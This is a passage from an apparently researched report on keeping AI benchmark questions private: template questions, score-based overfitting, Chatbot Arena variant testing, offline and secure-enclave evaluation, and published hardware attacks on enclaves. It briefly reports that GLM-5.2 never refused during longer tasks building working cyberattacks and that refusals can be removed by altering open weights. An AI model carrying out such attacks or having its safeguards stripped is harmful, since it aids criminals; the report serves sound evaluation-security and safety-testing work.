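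The gap between scores of 75 and 5 is still too large for favouritism alone to explain. Most of the other benchmarks publish their questions, which hurts longevity on any reasonable scale. The longevity score is less useful for judging exposure through an API, because the version of the checklist that Ghosh and colleagues published counts sending prompts to the model's vendor against a benchmark's correctness, not its longevity. AILuminate could therefore score well on longevity while sending its whole official set to every developer it tests. MLCommons itself expects the benchmark to degrade over time.

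### Generating questions from templates

A script can write a new question for every run. In the chemistry test, a template might be a question about how much sodium hydroxide neutralises a given volume of acid. The script would choose the volume and concentration, then calculate the answer. Truong and colleagues recommend this approach for commercial models because a logged question will not appear again. They also cite theoretical work in which some randomness in a test reduces the incentive for the people being judged to game it.

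The template can still leak. After receiving a few versions of the neutralisation question, a developer could write a script to generate thousands more and train on them. The model would learn to solve that type of problem, so its score would be misleading as a measure of chemistry in general, though still fine if the evaluator only wants to know about neutralisation. It is therefore safer to count exposure by template than by question.

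Templates also make a test look more precise than it is. Suppose 300 questions come from 30 templates. If a model that can solve one version of a template can solve them all, the test effectively contains 30 questions, and at 50% accuracy the standard error is 9.1 points, not 2.9. The ARC Prize Foundation's check for originality in ARC-AGI-3 could help here. Under this check, two games are probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

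Developers can produce lookalike questions even when the real ones stay secret. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could have a model invent puzzles in the public format, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation believes something like this has happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it noticed that the model correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

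This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but not that the unpublished sets had leaked, because the colour code is public. In *ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation said it could not tell whether the training was deliberate or how much it had raised scores.

The foundation responded by making the unpublished games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones. For ARC-AGI-2, it had matched the sets so closely that it expected scores to differ by less than 1 point. Matched sets make overfitting easier to notice, but they also make training on lookalikes more effective. With different sets, it is harder to know what a gap between the scores means. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the unpublished ones, while the foundation's current policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set. Training on lookalikes is also more effective for AILuminate,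 because MLCommons drew its practice and official prompts at random from the same pool.

### What repeated scores reveal

A developer can fit a model to the quirks of test questions it has never seen by keeping every change that raises the model's score. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites a proof of this by Blum and Hardt.

In the best-known example, four ARC-AGI-1 competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles, and participants received roughly 10,000 scores. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the foundation's paper on the second version, teams could infer features of the hidden puzzles from how their scores changed. The foundation considered this a substantial risk but did not measure how much scores had risen as a result.

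Scores can also reveal answers that were withheld. A score out of 100 has 101 possible values, so it conveys at most 6.7 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. The answer key to 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each contains 200 bits. A developer that had the questions would therefore need at least 31 exact scores to reconstruct the key. The simpler method of changing one answer at a time and watching the score would take a few hundred. This is a good reason to give a developer one score per finished model and to round it. AILuminate's overall result is one of five grades, which conveys at most 2.3 bits, although its separate category results add to that.

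*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) proposed using one set of puzzles for scores during a competition and another for the final result, as the competition site Kaggle does. Since ARC-AGI-2, contestants have received their running scores on the semi-private puzzles, and scores on the private puzzles determine the winner. The 2025 contest alone attracted 15,154 entries, which is more than the total number of ARC-AGI-1 scores that had worried the foundation.

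*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a contest entrant's report, shows how useful running scores can be. The entrant learned from them that one version of a model scored about 15 points lower than another. The drop was clearly real, because repeated runs of one system had varied by only about 2 points. The entrant also learned that longer attempts left many hidden puzzles unanswered within the time limit. Such learning is a normal part of the contest, and the separate final set prevents it from distorting the result.

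Commercial developers can exploit private scores too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. The site did not require Meta to publish all the scores. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, a competitor of Meta, and disclosed that Cohere had also submitted models to the site.

In the earlier example of 27 equally good variants with independent errors, the best score was about two standard errors too high, or 5.8 points on a test of 300 questions. The gain is smaller when all the variants answer the same questions, because an easy set raises all their scores without giving any of them an advantage. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which reduces it to about 4.1 points for a correlation of 0.5. Variants of one model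 tend to make the same mistakes, so the correlation could be higher than that.

Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of questions, but its scores also vary by chance. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. In the team's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points.

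Arena, which operates the site, replied that a policy it published in March 2024 let any company test as many variants as the site had capacity for. It objected that the identical models' scores were within each other's margins of error, and that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. Arena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, argues that choosing a variant that really is better should not count as bias, since a benchmark is supposed to help people find the best model.

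Arena is right about the size of the effect if its vote counts are typical. Singh and colleagues' margins of about 20 points imply a standard error of roughly 10, so the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high. Arena's figure of 11 points implies a smaller standard error, which would result from more votes. But the overlapping margins don't answer the complaint, because a company that can publish the higher score from two equally good variants benefits from chance differences between them. Testing more variants also gives a company more data. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of the site's prompts that they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

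Arena's strongest argument is that the bias fades as new users vote on the released model. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. A private test with fixed questions doesn't correct itself this way, because running the winner again on the same questions mostly repeats the same luck. The evaluator has to score the chosen variant on questions that weren't used to choose it. With the bank of 1,200, that would mean 300 questions to compare the variants and another 300 for the published score, or half the bank for one model if each question is used only once.

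## Testing offline, on hardware the developer does not control

Rationing questions slows their exposure but doesn't stop it, because every run through an API still sends part of the test to the developer. If the model runs on a machine the developer can't see into, the evaluator can reuse the same questions. Evaluators can arrange this easily for open-weight models. For leading closed models, no well-documented case exists apart from trials with secure enclaves.

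| Arrangement | Who must be trusted | What could still leak | Done with a leading closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator runs downloaded weights | Its own staff, and any company whose machines it rents | Questions, through the rented machines, the software or an agent with internet access | No, because the weights aren't available |
| A contest host runs submitted programs offline | The organiser and the host | Scores, and questions if entrants can see their program's output | No |
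| A third party holds both the weights and the questions | The third party, by both sides | Either side's secret | No public case with a neutral host |
| The evaluator brings the test to an isolated machine at the developer's site | The developer, which owns the machine | Questions, through hidden logs or storage | No public case |

### Running downloaded weights

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes an official test of this kind. The US centre downloaded the Chinese model's weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud-based servers. It did the same with models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, and did not use either company's API or any outside hosting service.

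A model's weights are a file of numbers, so they can't send a question anywhere by themselves. The software that loads them could, and so could an AI agent with internet access during the test. An evaluator can guard against both by using software it trusts and disconnecting the machine after the download. An evaluator that rents the machine also has to trust the cloud company.

An evaluator that runs a model itself can make a good model look weak by using a wrong setting. CAISI used the settings that Z.ai recommends. It chose a compressed version of the model, which stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. It then checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two public tests. Scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt format that Z.ai supplies for mathematics. Other evaluators should also check that they can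 reproduce published scores on public tests, which exposes no private questions.

PortBench, a CAISI benchmark in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, was the only unpublished capability test in the assessment. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. On PortBench it scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test, it trailed Opus 4.8 by only 12 points. Contamination of the public test could explain the smaller gap, but the two tests involve different work, and GLM-5.2 may be worse at rewriting whole programs.

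CAISI tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models on PortBench through cloud APIs, so the tasks left its machines, although it could keep the hidden checks that grade the finished programs. A test stays offline only if every model that takes it runs offline, so an evaluator that wants to compare open and closed models should write two matched sets of questions and never send one of them to an API.

### Large models and late weights

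Self-hosting is becoming expensive. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 3,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI used, holds 141 gigabytes, so the evaluator needs at least 22 of them for the weights, not counting memory for the questions and answers. Compressing the weights further would reduce that number, but the evaluator would then have to check that compression hadn't lowered the scores.

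Few university groups own such hardware, but they can pay a hosting company to run the model, as Epoch did with DeepSeek-V3.2. The US government has considered this too. Hansen reports in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, asked early in 2026 which companies could quickly host newly released open-weight models for CAISI's tests, and specified that they should not retain the data. An evaluator who uses a hosting company relies on that company's promise to delete the questions instead of the developer's. This is usually an improvement, since a company that only rents out computers has less use for test questions than one that trains models.

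Developers may also release the weights only after a model launches. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026 and planned to release its weights by July 27, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). For K3.1 Pro, the planned delay was 12 days. Artificial Analysis scored that model at launch, presumably through Moonshot's servers. A joint UK–US study of Kimi K3's hacking ability appeared three days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, so the testers may have had to use its API too. An evaluator with a private test would do better to wait for the weights, even if that means missing the launch-day coverage.

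### An offline contest

The ARC Prize competition keeps its private puzzles from entrants by having each team submit its code to the contest site Kaggle, which runs it on the puzzles. ARC Prize allows no internet access during the run, which excludes any system that depends on the API of a model such as GPT or Claude. Teams must publish their code before they receive official scores on the private set. Outsiders can then inspect a winning program or run it offline on their own puzzles.

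The entrants have little to hide from the host, since they have to publish anyway. But the foundation has to trust Kaggle with its most secret puzzles, and Kaggle belongs to Google, which develops Gemini. Nothing suggests that Google has misused this position, but the private set is within reach of at least one AI developer. The host also has to withhold each program's output from its entrants and return only a score, because a program could copy the puzzles into its answers.

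In the 2025 contest, the best of 1,455 teams scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The winners, two researchers at the chip company Nvidia, had adapted a model with 4 billion parameters, according to the company. The foundation also verified a score of 54% for a commercial system, Google's Gemini 3 Pro inside a harness from the company Poetiq. The harness is software that makes the model check and revise its answers over many rounds. Gemini runs on Google's servers, so the foundation tested it on the semi-private puzzles, which commercial APIs had already received.

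A suspicious reader might conclude that the semi-private puzzles had leaked and that the leak was worth 30 points. But the figures in *ARC Prize 2025* show how much else differed:

| System | Puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia team's 4-billion-parameter model | Private | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | Semi-private | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | Semi-private | 54% | $31 |

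Adding Poetiq's harness to Gemini accounted for 23 of the 30 points, at 38 times the cost, with the same model and set of puzzles. The other 7 points separate Gemini alone from the Nvidia team's much smaller model. With 120 puzzles in each set, the standard error of that difference is about 5.8 points, so two equally good systems could differ by 7 points by chance. A leak may still have helped Gemini, but these scores can't show whether it did or by how much.

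To measure a leak, the foundation would have to run one system on both sets with the same budget. Even with sets this closely matched, a system that scored around 54% would need a gap of about 13 points between its two scores before chance became an unlikely explanation. The foundation also can't run Gemini on the private puzzles through the API without exposing them. Nor would the comparison detect training on similar puzzles, which offline testing doesn't prevent and which should raise the score on both sets. The Nvidia team made heavy use of artificially generated puzzles, which the contest allows.

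The 2026 results further weaken the claim that the 30-point gap in 2025 measured leakage. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private set (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*), and three other teams passed 85%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.8% on the semi-private set, less than 3 points higher than Chen. If the 2025 gap had measured leakage, leakage must have almost disappeared during a year in which the foundation sent the semi-private puzzles to many more commercial models. The gap more likely narrowed because the offline systems improved.

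### Bringing a closed model to a private test

A developer could send its model's weights to the evaluator, but Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a leading developer has done so to protect a benchmark. Some evaluators do get direct access for work that requires it, such as studying a model's internal activations, but they tend to be the developer's own employees or others with close ties to it. Developers' apparent reluctance is understandable, since they can't take back a stolen copy and the thief can run it without safeguards, whereas an evaluator whose test leaks mostly has to spend time and money writing new questions.

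A third party trusted by both the developer and the evaluator could hold the weights and the questions, run the test and release only the score. It would need strong security, because a single break-in could expose both. It would also need enough hardware to run the model and enough independence from the developer to satisfy the evaluator.

Cloud platforms already offer some protection against exposing test questions to a model's developer. An evaluator that tests Claude through Amazon's platform may be able to keep its questions off Anthropic's servers. But few evaluators would call Amazon neutral, because it is a large investor in Anthropic and develops its own models.

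Trask and colleagues cite MedPerf, an MLCommons platform for testing medical AI on private data that never leaves the institution holding it. Hospitals have strong legal and ethical reasons not to send out patient records, so a developer that wants its model tested on them has to send the model to the hospital. AI benchmarks don't have the same legal protection, and a benchmark's owner has much less bargaining power than a hospital.

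The evaluator could instead visit the developer. The developer would load the model onto a machine with no network connection, and the evaluator would bring the questions on an encrypted drive, run the test and leave with the results. The US agreements that permit testing in classified environments may lead to a similar arrangement in a room the government provides.

A visit would protect the weights better than the questions. A thousand questions of a thousand characters each fit in one megabyte, while a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three million times larger. A strict limit on how much data may leave the room would stop anyone from removing the weights, but an ordinary log file could contain the whole test. The evaluator would therefore want to keep or destroy every drive in the machine afterwards. It would still have to trust the developer's assurance that the machine had no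 hidden storage and was running the model the public uses.

### From an open model to a closed one

Evaluators can seldom test a leading closed model offline. They could test an open model and estimate the closed model's results, but the gap between them varies by subject, and no fixed correction would fit all the results reported so far. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, while in hacking it matched a Claude model from February. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on the joint UK–US hacking test, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Yet three months later, Franzen reported that K3.1 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index.

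If an open model can carry out a dangerous task, stronger closed models probably can too, at least with their safeguards off. But if the open model fails, the evaluator learns very little about the closed ones.

An offline score may not apply to the model as its developer serves it. A company can add filters, hidden instructions and tools behind its API, or compress the model differently. CAISI warns that tests through the Chinese companies' APIs might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. The software around a model can also change its ability scores considerably. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 under the foundation's standard set-up and 100% with an adapter that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. For Gemini 4 Argon, the two scores were 49.8% and 97.5%. An evaluator that runs a model offline has to build this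 software itself, and may get a much lower score than a customer would.

For a dangerous-capability test of an open-weight model, however, the offline result is more useful than the API result, because a criminal can download the model and avoid the company's filters. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without adding any filters. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks. Even these results understate the risk, because anyone with the weights can alter them to remove the refusals, and CAISI did not test a version altered in this way. An evaluator with its own copy could make and test such a version without asking the developer for permission or revealing what the test is about.

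An evaluator can also try out a new test offline on an open model to find ambiguous questions, broken marking scripts and tasks that are far too easy. It can then fix or discard the faulty questions before sending any to a closed model's API.

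## Testing inside a secure enclave

An evaluator can't run a leading closed model on its own machines, because the developer won't hand over the weights. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator can't read, lets the developer load its weights and the evaluator load its questions without either seeing the other's material. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several testing bodies announced that they had tested a commercial Gemini model this way, with "cryptographic guarantees" that the prompts stayed private. An enclave protects questions from accidental logging much better than an ordinary API does. Whether it would also stop a developer determined to read them depends on who owns the machine, who checks its software and how much of the code the evaluator can read.

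### How an enclave hides data from the machine's owner

A customer who rents a cloud computer normally has to trust the cloud company not to read the data on the machine, and not to run a different program from the one requested and send back false results. Enclaves address both risks with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each processor. Trask and colleagues explain that the chip derives a private signing key and a matching public key from these numbers. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the public keys of its genuine chips, so anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.

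The chip also creates a separate key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. It uses this key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, while software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. An administrator who copied the memory or the disk would get only scrambled data. The processor decrypts the data internally to work on it, so an enclave runs almost as fast as an ordinary machine.

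Encrypted memory doesn't protect the questions if the program inside the enclave sends them to the developer, so the evaluator has to know exactly which software is running before it uploads anything. As the machine starts, each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application, computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The chip then signs a report of the collected hashes, called an attestation.

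A fingerprint shows that some fixed program is running, but not what the program does. To learn that, the evaluator needs the source code and a reproducible build, which turns the same source into an identical file every time. Anyone can then rebuild the program and compare fingerprints. One honest outsider can expose a substituted program by publishing a mismatch, so not every evaluator has to run the check.

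Before sending its questions, the evaluator gives the enclave a random number that must appear in the attestation report, which prevents the host from replaying an old one. The evaluator checks the chip's signature on the report and compares every fingerprint with the expected value. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The evaluator uses that key to set up an encrypted connection, so only the enclave it has just checked should be able to read the questions.

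Nobody outside the chip company can rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, so the evaluator has to trust Intel or AMD. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable because the layers are identical for every customer, and a host can't alter them to target one. The security company Census Labs tested Intel's and Nvidia's attestation tools hands-on in *Challenging the boundaries of CC*. It found that the main procedures worked as expected, but it listed the unverifiable firmware and the concentration of trust in the vendors among the problems to solve before enclaves can give consistent guarantees at scale.

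### How two parties run a test together

These protections shield one customer from a cloud company, but a private test must protect an evaluator and a developer from each other. Trask and colleagues adapt a classic puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave containing a short public program that accepts both balances, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the attestation before they enter their balances.

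With PySyft, the open-source software that OpenMined develops for this purpose, a model test goes as follows:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its questions and its marking code.
2. One of them rents the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Both request an attestation and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test, with the right format but invented content.
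5. Each uploads its code and private files through an encrypted connection.
6. Each reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved it.
7. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

A model's answer often repeats much of the question, so a developer that received the full answers could reconstruct a good part of the test. The developer faces a similar risk, because the evaluator's marking code could copy pieces of the model's weights into the results. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a design from the University of Cambridge, allows the marking code to release only a single combined result. This protects both sides, but the evaluator cannot read the answers to find out whether a low score came from ignorance, refusals or a badly worded question.

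### Confining code that one side keeps secret

The two millionaires can both read their program, whereas an AI developer usually won't show outsiders its inference code, the software that runs the weights, because it contains trade secrets. An evaluator may also want to hide its marking methods. But code that only one side has read could copy the other side's files to an outside server.

Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. Even elaborate model code is built from small operations, many of them from public libraries such as PyTorch. The list can include PyTorch's operation for adding two grids of numbers, which can't contact another computer, but not a function that starts a network server. A tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden code against the list, and the enclave sends the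 other side the redacted code with confirmation that it passed. The evaluator then knows that the hidden parts only do arithmetic, without learning which arithmetic or in what order.

If even one function on the approved list can write to a shared log, questions could leak. Code limited to arithmetic could also hide information in the model's answers, which is another reason not to send the answers to the developer. Companies also write their own fast routines that aren't in any public library. Someone would have to read those routines before adding them to the list, and they may contain the companies' trade secrets.

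### What the protection costs in computing time

TRUCE, the Microsoft proposal for private benchmarking, directly compares methods. Rajore and colleagues ran Llama2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage. The totals in the table are their time per question multiplied by the test's 5,153 questions.

| Method | Time per question | Time for the whole test | Data sent |
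|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine that both sides trust | 0.05298 seconds | 4 minutes 33 seconds | 26 gigabytes |
| Enclave | 0.05354 seconds | 4 minutes 36 seconds | 26 gigabytes |
| Secure multi-party computation | 12.269 seconds | 17 hours 34 minutes | 199,000 gigabytes |

Rajore and colleagues found that the enclave added about 1% to the running time. That figure is rough because they timed only ten samples of 100 tokens each, but it is consistent with the overhead of under 5% that Trask and colleagues cite from Nvidia. For a model that fits on one chip, speed is no longer a good reason to refuse an enclave test.

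Secure multi-party computation, a purely mathematical method that needs no protected chip, was about 230 times slower than the ordinary machine. Each side splits its secret numbers into random-looking pieces, gives some of them to the other side, and computes on the pieces it then holds. For example, if the evaluator's secret is 5 and the developer's is 7, they can find the sum while keeping only the last two digits of every result. The evaluator splits 5 into 62 and 43, which add up to 105, which becomes 5. It keeps 62 and sends 43. The developer splits 7 into 81 and 26, keeps 81 and sends 26. The evaluator adds 62 and 26 to get 88, and the developer adds 81 and 43 to get 124, which becomes 24. They add 88 and 24 to get 112, which becomes 12, the correct sum.

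Neither side could learn the other's secret from the piece it received, because that piece was random. The sum reveals the secrets in an example this small, but a real test produces one score computed from billions of numbers.

Addition is fast because each side can do it alone, but multiplication requires the two sides to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications to produce one word. Rajore and colleagues' two machines exchanged about 39 gigabytes per question. Sending that much data over their network would take about 12 or 13 seconds, so the connection was probably the bottleneck. The method suits a short multiple-choice test of a small model, but it would be far too slow for a reasoning model that writes 100,000 tokens per problem.

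With multi-party computation, the evaluator doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer or a cloud company. But systems like the one in TRUCE require both sides to know the model's architecture, which developers of closed models often keep secret, and the fastest versions depend on both sides following the agreed procedure honestly.

Some enclaves are also slow. Schnabl and colleagues used one on Amazon's cloud that had no graphics processor (GPU), the chip that AI models normally run on. Their compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected GPU. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, the same number of ordinary processor cores without an enclave cost $2.61, and the GPU cost $0.12. Doing without a GPU therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, and the enclave then roughly doubled it. Compression and a shorter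 context also appear to have lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 58.9% to 51.4%, so an evaluator that reported only the enclave score would have understated the model's ability.

### From five rows of public data to a commercial model

OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute tested the procedure in 2024 using only a public model and public data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential questions.

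The exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds, or about 4% of the time. The participants spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving the computation. That is quick for an agreement between two organisations, but these participants had no secrets to protect and only a simple public model to discuss. Lawyers and security staff would take much longer over a commercial model. Some participants found that the process showed them too much technical detail, and asked for a simpler sign that the enclave was secure, like the padlock in a web browser.

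In the August 2026 pilot, AVERI, a nonprofit research institute that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed before. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model on its own private prompts, which were written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the result as confidentiality in both directions: neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

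The two trials divided the work differently:

| Role | 2024 test | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic, using GPT-2 as a stand-in | Google DeepMind |
| Owner of the prompts | UK institute, using a public dataset | MLCommons; Singapore's institute |
| Cloud host | Microsoft | Google |
| Main processor | AMD | Intel |
| GPU | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia H100 |
| Attestation service | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google, with Nvidia's software for the GPU |

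The pilot is the first public case of a developer putting its own commercial weights into an enclave with someone else's unpublished test. This is an advance because Google's lawyers, engineers and security staff had to agree to it, and getting such agreement had been a bigger obstacle than the hardware. But the model was small and from a generation Google had already replaced, so its weights were among the least valuable Google could have offered. Trask and colleagues do not report how many prompts the evaluators ran or how the model scored, so it is hard to judge whether the set-up could handle a full benchmark.

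The people who describe the pilot as a success also took part in it. Staff from Google, OpenMined, AVERI, MLCommons and Singapore's institute wrote the paper. Its lead author, Andrew Trask, lists Google and OpenMined as affiliations, and Google was an early funder of PySyft. They disclose the pilot's main weaknesses, but an outside security audit would be more convincing.

### The pilot's guarantee and its exceptions

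*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's announcement, says without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical paper lists three exceptions to the design that is supposed to ensure this.

The most serious problem is that some of the code was proprietary to Google, so the evaluators couldn't inspect it and the approved list couldn't cover it. To run Gemini using only building blocks from open-source libraries, Google would have had to replace its own routines, which the team judged too much work for the project. If evaluators can't read a program, an attestation proves to them only that the machine is running that program. Trask and colleagues warn elsewhere in the same paper that untrusted black-box code could copy a user's data out of an enclave. They told AVERI about the problem, and AVERI accepted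 the set-up.

The evaluators also couldn't rebuild an identical copy of Confidential Space, the operating system that ran inside the enclave, because each build uses private signing keys that only Google has. Google publishes the system's source code and expected fingerprints, and an outside party has validated the build process. An evaluator can confirm that a fingerprint is on Google's list, but has to rely on Google's assurance and the outside validation that the listed program matches the published source.

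In the pilot, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI relied on a Google service to confirm that Google's machine was running the approved software. In the full design, each party checks the chip manufacturer's signature for itself.

These exceptions are much more important because Google was both the cloud company and the developer in the pilot, and the developer was the one party that wasn't supposed to see the prompts. Trask and colleagues argue that breaking an enclave's privacy would take collusion between the cloud company and the chip manufacturer, which have little reason to conspire against a customer. That argument is sensible when the cloud company has no interest in the test, but Google had one. It also wouldn't have needed Intel's help, since it could have put a leak in the part of its own code that the evaluators couldn't read.

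There is no sign that Google did anything of the kind. The pilot gave strong protection against accidental training on API logs, because the prompts never passed through the API. The uninspected code could still have sent something out through a forgotten crash report or usage log, but that is less likely than a mistake with ordinary logs. The evaluators still relied mainly on Google's honesty to prevent deliberate theft. "Cryptographic guarantees" is therefore too strong a description of the pilot, though it may suit a later version in which the code is open to inspection and another company runs the machine.

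MLCommons must now decide whether the AILuminate prompts from the pilot still belong in the reserve set. They no longer meet the set's strict definition because a model has processed them. If MLCommons fully trusts the enclave, it can keep reusing them, which is the main practical benefit of the method. A cautious evaluator would reuse them on other companies' models but would not count them as completely unseen by Google.

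### What attacks on the hardware imply

Researchers with physical access to a machine have repeatedly broken its enclaves. In 2025, a team at KU Leuven extracted sensitive data from protected cloud servers with a device that cost less than €50. Team member Jo Van Bulck concluded that even the most advanced versions of the technology were "still vulnerable if an attacker has limited physical access" to a server's motherboard. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD TEEs* describes TEE.fail, an attack by researchers at Purdue and Georgia Tech that worked on newer machines and cost under $1,000. They extracted keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, including attestation keys they could use to defeat the protection on Nvidia's GPUs too.

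Intel and AMD responded that they don't design these products to resist attackers with physical access. That may be reasonable for a bank that rents a server from a large cloud company and worries mainly about hackers, but it leaves a large gap for an evaluator if the company being tested has physical access to the server.

In September 2026, a month after Google announced the pilot, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker with physical access could forge attestation reports on Intel TDX, the technology that protected the pilot's main processor. A forged report is worse for an evaluator than a leak from one machine, because the evaluator could check every signature and fingerprint, find them all correct, and still send its questions to a computer with no working protection. These attacks also weaken the argument about collusion, because a host with access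 to the hardware may be able to break the protection without the manufacturer's help.

Some attacks don't require physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports a 2026 flaw that let a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge their attestations. The 2024 test used AMD's technology, but with no secret material. A host may also learn something without breaking the encryption, by watching how a protected program uses memory and shared parts of the processor. According to *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026), most deployments exclude such side channels from their security guarantees and leave the problem to software developers who lack practical tools for it.

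The connection between the evaluator and the enclave can also fail. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into diversion attacks, in which a user verifies a genuine enclave but sends data to a different, compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected systems from Meta and Edgeless Systems. The article doesn't list PySyft as affected, but PySyft relies on a similar link, so an evaluator should ask whether anyone has tested it against diversion.

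Ordinary software mistakes are another weakness. The security company Trail of Bits audited the enclave system that Meta built for AI features in WhatsApp and found 28 issues, eight of them severe. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the system loaded some configuration files after taking its fingerprint. A malicious insider could have used those files to load harmful code while users still saw a correct attestation. Meta fixed the problem after the audit. An evaluator should therefore ask which files the fingerprint covers, and whether they include the settings files that determine how the model runs.

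This matters more when the test is more valuable. Google seems very unlikely to send someone into a data centre to modify a server for a few hundred safety prompts, since the prompts would be worth little and discovery would be very embarrassing. A developer would have a stronger motive if the result decided whether a government allowed it to release a model.

The simplest improvement is to rent the enclave from a company that neither develops the tested model nor works for the evaluator. This host needs less trust than a third party that holds the weights and questions in readable form, because it would have to attack its own hardware to see them. Letting the evaluator host the enclave would protect the questions better, but it would give the evaluator physical access to a machine containing the weights. An evaluator can also refuse machines whose firmware is older than a chosen version.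 That helps with flaws the manufacturer has fixed in software, but not with weaknesses in the hardware design.

Schnabl and colleagues point out that running the same test on several manufacturers' enclaves makes the score more trustworthy but the weights and questions less secure. If Intel's and AMD's machines produce the same score, a reader can believe it even if one type turns out to be broken. But both machines hold the weights and questions, so an attacker needs to break only one machine to steal them.

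### Models spread over many chips

The pilot's model ran on a single Nvidia H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3,000 gigabytes of weights, which would need at least 38 such chips, not counting the memory for questions and answers. Each chip would have to pass a check that it was genuine, and all traffic between the chips would have to be encrypted.

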